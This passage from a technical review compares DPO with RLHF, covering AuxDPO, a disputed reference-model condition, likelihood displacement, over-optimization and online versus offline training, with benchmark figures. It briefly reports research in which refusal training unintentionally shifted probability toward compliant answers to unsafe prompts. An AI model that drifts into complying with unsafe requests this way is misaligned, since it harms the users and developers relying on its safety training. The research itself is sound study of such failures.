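The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the data. A penalty restricts these numbers to changes in reward that, to a first approximation, would leave the RLHF solution the same. The numbers can then account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't represent. In the example, AuxDPO reaches θ = −0.5/β whatever the mix of comparisons, provided they link all three responses. At β = 10, this is −0.05, close to the maximizer of J within the class, −0.053. At β = 1, AuxDPO reaches −0.5, only about half of the maximizer's −0.995. The theory holds for large β, but developers usually choose a small one.

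Gopalan and colleagues compared AuxDPO with DPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how often each model gave the better of two responses a higher score. Training with AuxDPO improved this accuracy more than training with DPO in all twelve comparisons. The researchers also tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's generated answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions.

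| Method | Trained on general preference data | Trained on MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

The gains are large, especially when the training data differ from the test data. But they don't show that a restricted policy class caused DPO's lower scores, since the extra numbers could also help by absorbing noise in the labels.

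### A claimed condition on the reference model

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the equivalence of the two methods also requires the RLHF optimum to give the preferred response in every pair a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition fails if the reference model gives the rejected response so much more probability than the preferred one that the reward cannot reverse the order.

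The toy case violates the condition. Labelers prefer C to A 88% of the time, but π* at β = 1 produces A 40% of the time and C 21%. π* still minimizes the DPO loss, with an average loss of 0.365 on this pair. Widening the gap between the log-ratios of C and A from 2 to 3 raises the average to 0.406, because the loss from the 12% of labels that favour A rises by more than the loss from the other 88% falls.

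The proof that the condition is necessary leaves out the minority of labels that favour the less preferred response. It relies on the loss falling when probability shifts towards the preferred response, which is true only if every label favours that response. On such one-sided data, the shift lowers the loss for any pair, whether or not the condition holds, so π* is never the DPO optimum. The proof that the condition is sufficient instead assumes labels drawn at the Bradley–Terry rates, and with those labels π* is optimal even when the condition fails. Whether DPO and RLHF agree therefore depends on whether the labels are one-sided, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had already shown, and not on the condition. Yang and colleagues themselves acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO works whichever response the policy prefers.

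Their measurements are still useful. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, they found that 45.5% of preference pairs violated the condition. The reference model's log-odds between the two responses had a standard deviation of 46.7 nats, while the reward added an average of only 0.20 nats, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a difference that small would mean labelers were almost indifferent, so the scores are probably not on that scale. But even a difference of 1 would add only 10 nats, so π* will often give the worse of two long responses a higher probability.

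Wills and colleagues cite a finding by Chen and colleagues that preference training often barely improves how reliably a model gives preferred responses the higher probability. The optimal policy also explains this result, because it always raises the odds of the better response relative to the reference model, but often not enough to make that response the more probable one.

Yang and colleagues propose Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which requires the preferred response to win by an additional margin. CPO had a win rate of 32.6% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, compared with 28.9% for DPO. They also made bad reference models by training on rejected responses. When they used a fifth of the data for this, CPO's length-adjusted win rate on a second benchmark was 27.6%, compared with 17.2% for DPO.

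A slowdown in DPO's updates could explain part of that gap. At β = 0.1, a preferred response that starts 47 nats behind the rejected one catches up only after its weight in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.009. CPO also has a different optimum, so its advantage may mean that π* itself is poor when the reference model is bad. It is unclear how the tested method relates to the published formula. The formula's margin is proportional to the inverse of each response's probability, and that inverse could exceed e¹⁰⁰ for a 200-token response. Every pair would then keep full weight throughout training and the margin setting would hardly matter, but it did matter in the tests.

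### Falling probability of preferred responses

During DPO training, the preferred responses in the data often become less probable, along with the rejected ones. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). It is expected when β is small, because the optimal policy π* also makes most preferred responses less probable than they are under the reference model. A response gains probability under π* only if its reward exceeds β log Z. For normal rewards with standard deviation 1, this threshold is 1/(2β) above the mean, or five standard deviations at β = 0.1. The better of two sampled responses averages only 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, so its log-probability is on average about 44 nats lower under π* than under the reference model. Fewer than one preferred response in a million would gain probability at β = 0.1, compared with about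 half at β = 1.

In the worst cases that Razin and colleagues observed, training a model to refuse unsafe prompts moved probability from the preferred responses to responses with the opposite meaning. π* rules this out if refusals have the higher reward, because it must then raise their odds against compliant answers. The DPO loss imposes no such requirement on answers missing from the data.

Razin and colleagues trace the problem to pairs whose two responses are similar. They score this similarity using the network's internal representations, and filtering out the highest-scoring pairs prevented the harmful shift. This fits the earlier argument that with one pair per prompt and a separate logit for each response, the preferred response could not lose probability, so shared parameters must be involved. A restricted policy class can also make preferred responses less likely at the exact minimum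 of the loss. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* gives an example in which DPO makes every response in the preference data less likely than under the reference model, because it wrongly infers high rewards for responses outside the data.

### Over-optimization without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still over-optimize. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) attributes this to overfitting the labelled pairs, since DPO never scores new responses during training.

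Tilting by a flawed reward can make the optimal policy's true quality rise and then fall as β changes. This can't explain a decline that continues during a single run at fixed β, because π* is then a fixed target. With one-sided labels, however, the DPO loss has no minimizer, which can explain the decline. The implicit rewards keep growing, and doubling them all has the same effect on the policy as halving β, so a long run behaves like one with an ever weaker penalty. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* concludes that DPO needs a large β to avoid overfitting, which also prevents it from learning as much as the data would allow. The paper's chi-squared variant can use a smaller β.

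### Online and offline training

DPO usually learns offline, from a fixed set of responses, while PPO learns online, from responses that the current policy generates. Fisch and colleagues cite six studies in which online methods could do better, especially when the reference model rarely gives high-reward responses. Xu and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO in all their tests, from dialogue to competitive programming. In the original DPO experiments, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO had done at least as well as PPO on sentiment, summarization and dialogue.

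If both methods optimized the same reward at the same β and reached π*, there would be no gap between them. A gap therefore implies that at least one method missed π* or that the two have different targets. Both explanations are plausible here. At small β, no realistic set of pairs sampled from the reference model contains responses that score as high as typical ones from π*, so DPO has to extrapolate to them. PPO's reward model also extrapolates, but PPO at least evaluates the policy on the responses it now produces. Yang and colleagues cite a study by Lin and colleagues in which DPO's implicit reward generalized worse than a separate reward model when the data changed.

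However, the comparison by Xu and colleagues doesn't isolate the effect of online sampling. One change they found important for PPO was gradually updating the reference model during training. This weakens the penalty, so PPO could end up further from the original reference model than π*, the optimal policy for that model and the stated β.

Fisch and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison by adding a reward model while keeping training offline. Their method, reward distillation, uses the reward model to score the responses in a fixed dataset, then trains the policy so that differences in implicit reward match differences in score. Because the scores are finite, one-sided labels no longer push the log-ratios to infinity. If the dataset is diverse enough, the optimum is the same as for RLHF with that reward model. A variant guards against errors by considering a family of plausible reward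 models.

These methods performed about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data. They did significantly better on deliberately biased data, particularly the cautious version. A separate reward model can therefore remove some of DPO's weaknesses without online sampling. But developers still need new samples and labels for responses that neither the existing labels nor the reward model's generalization covers.
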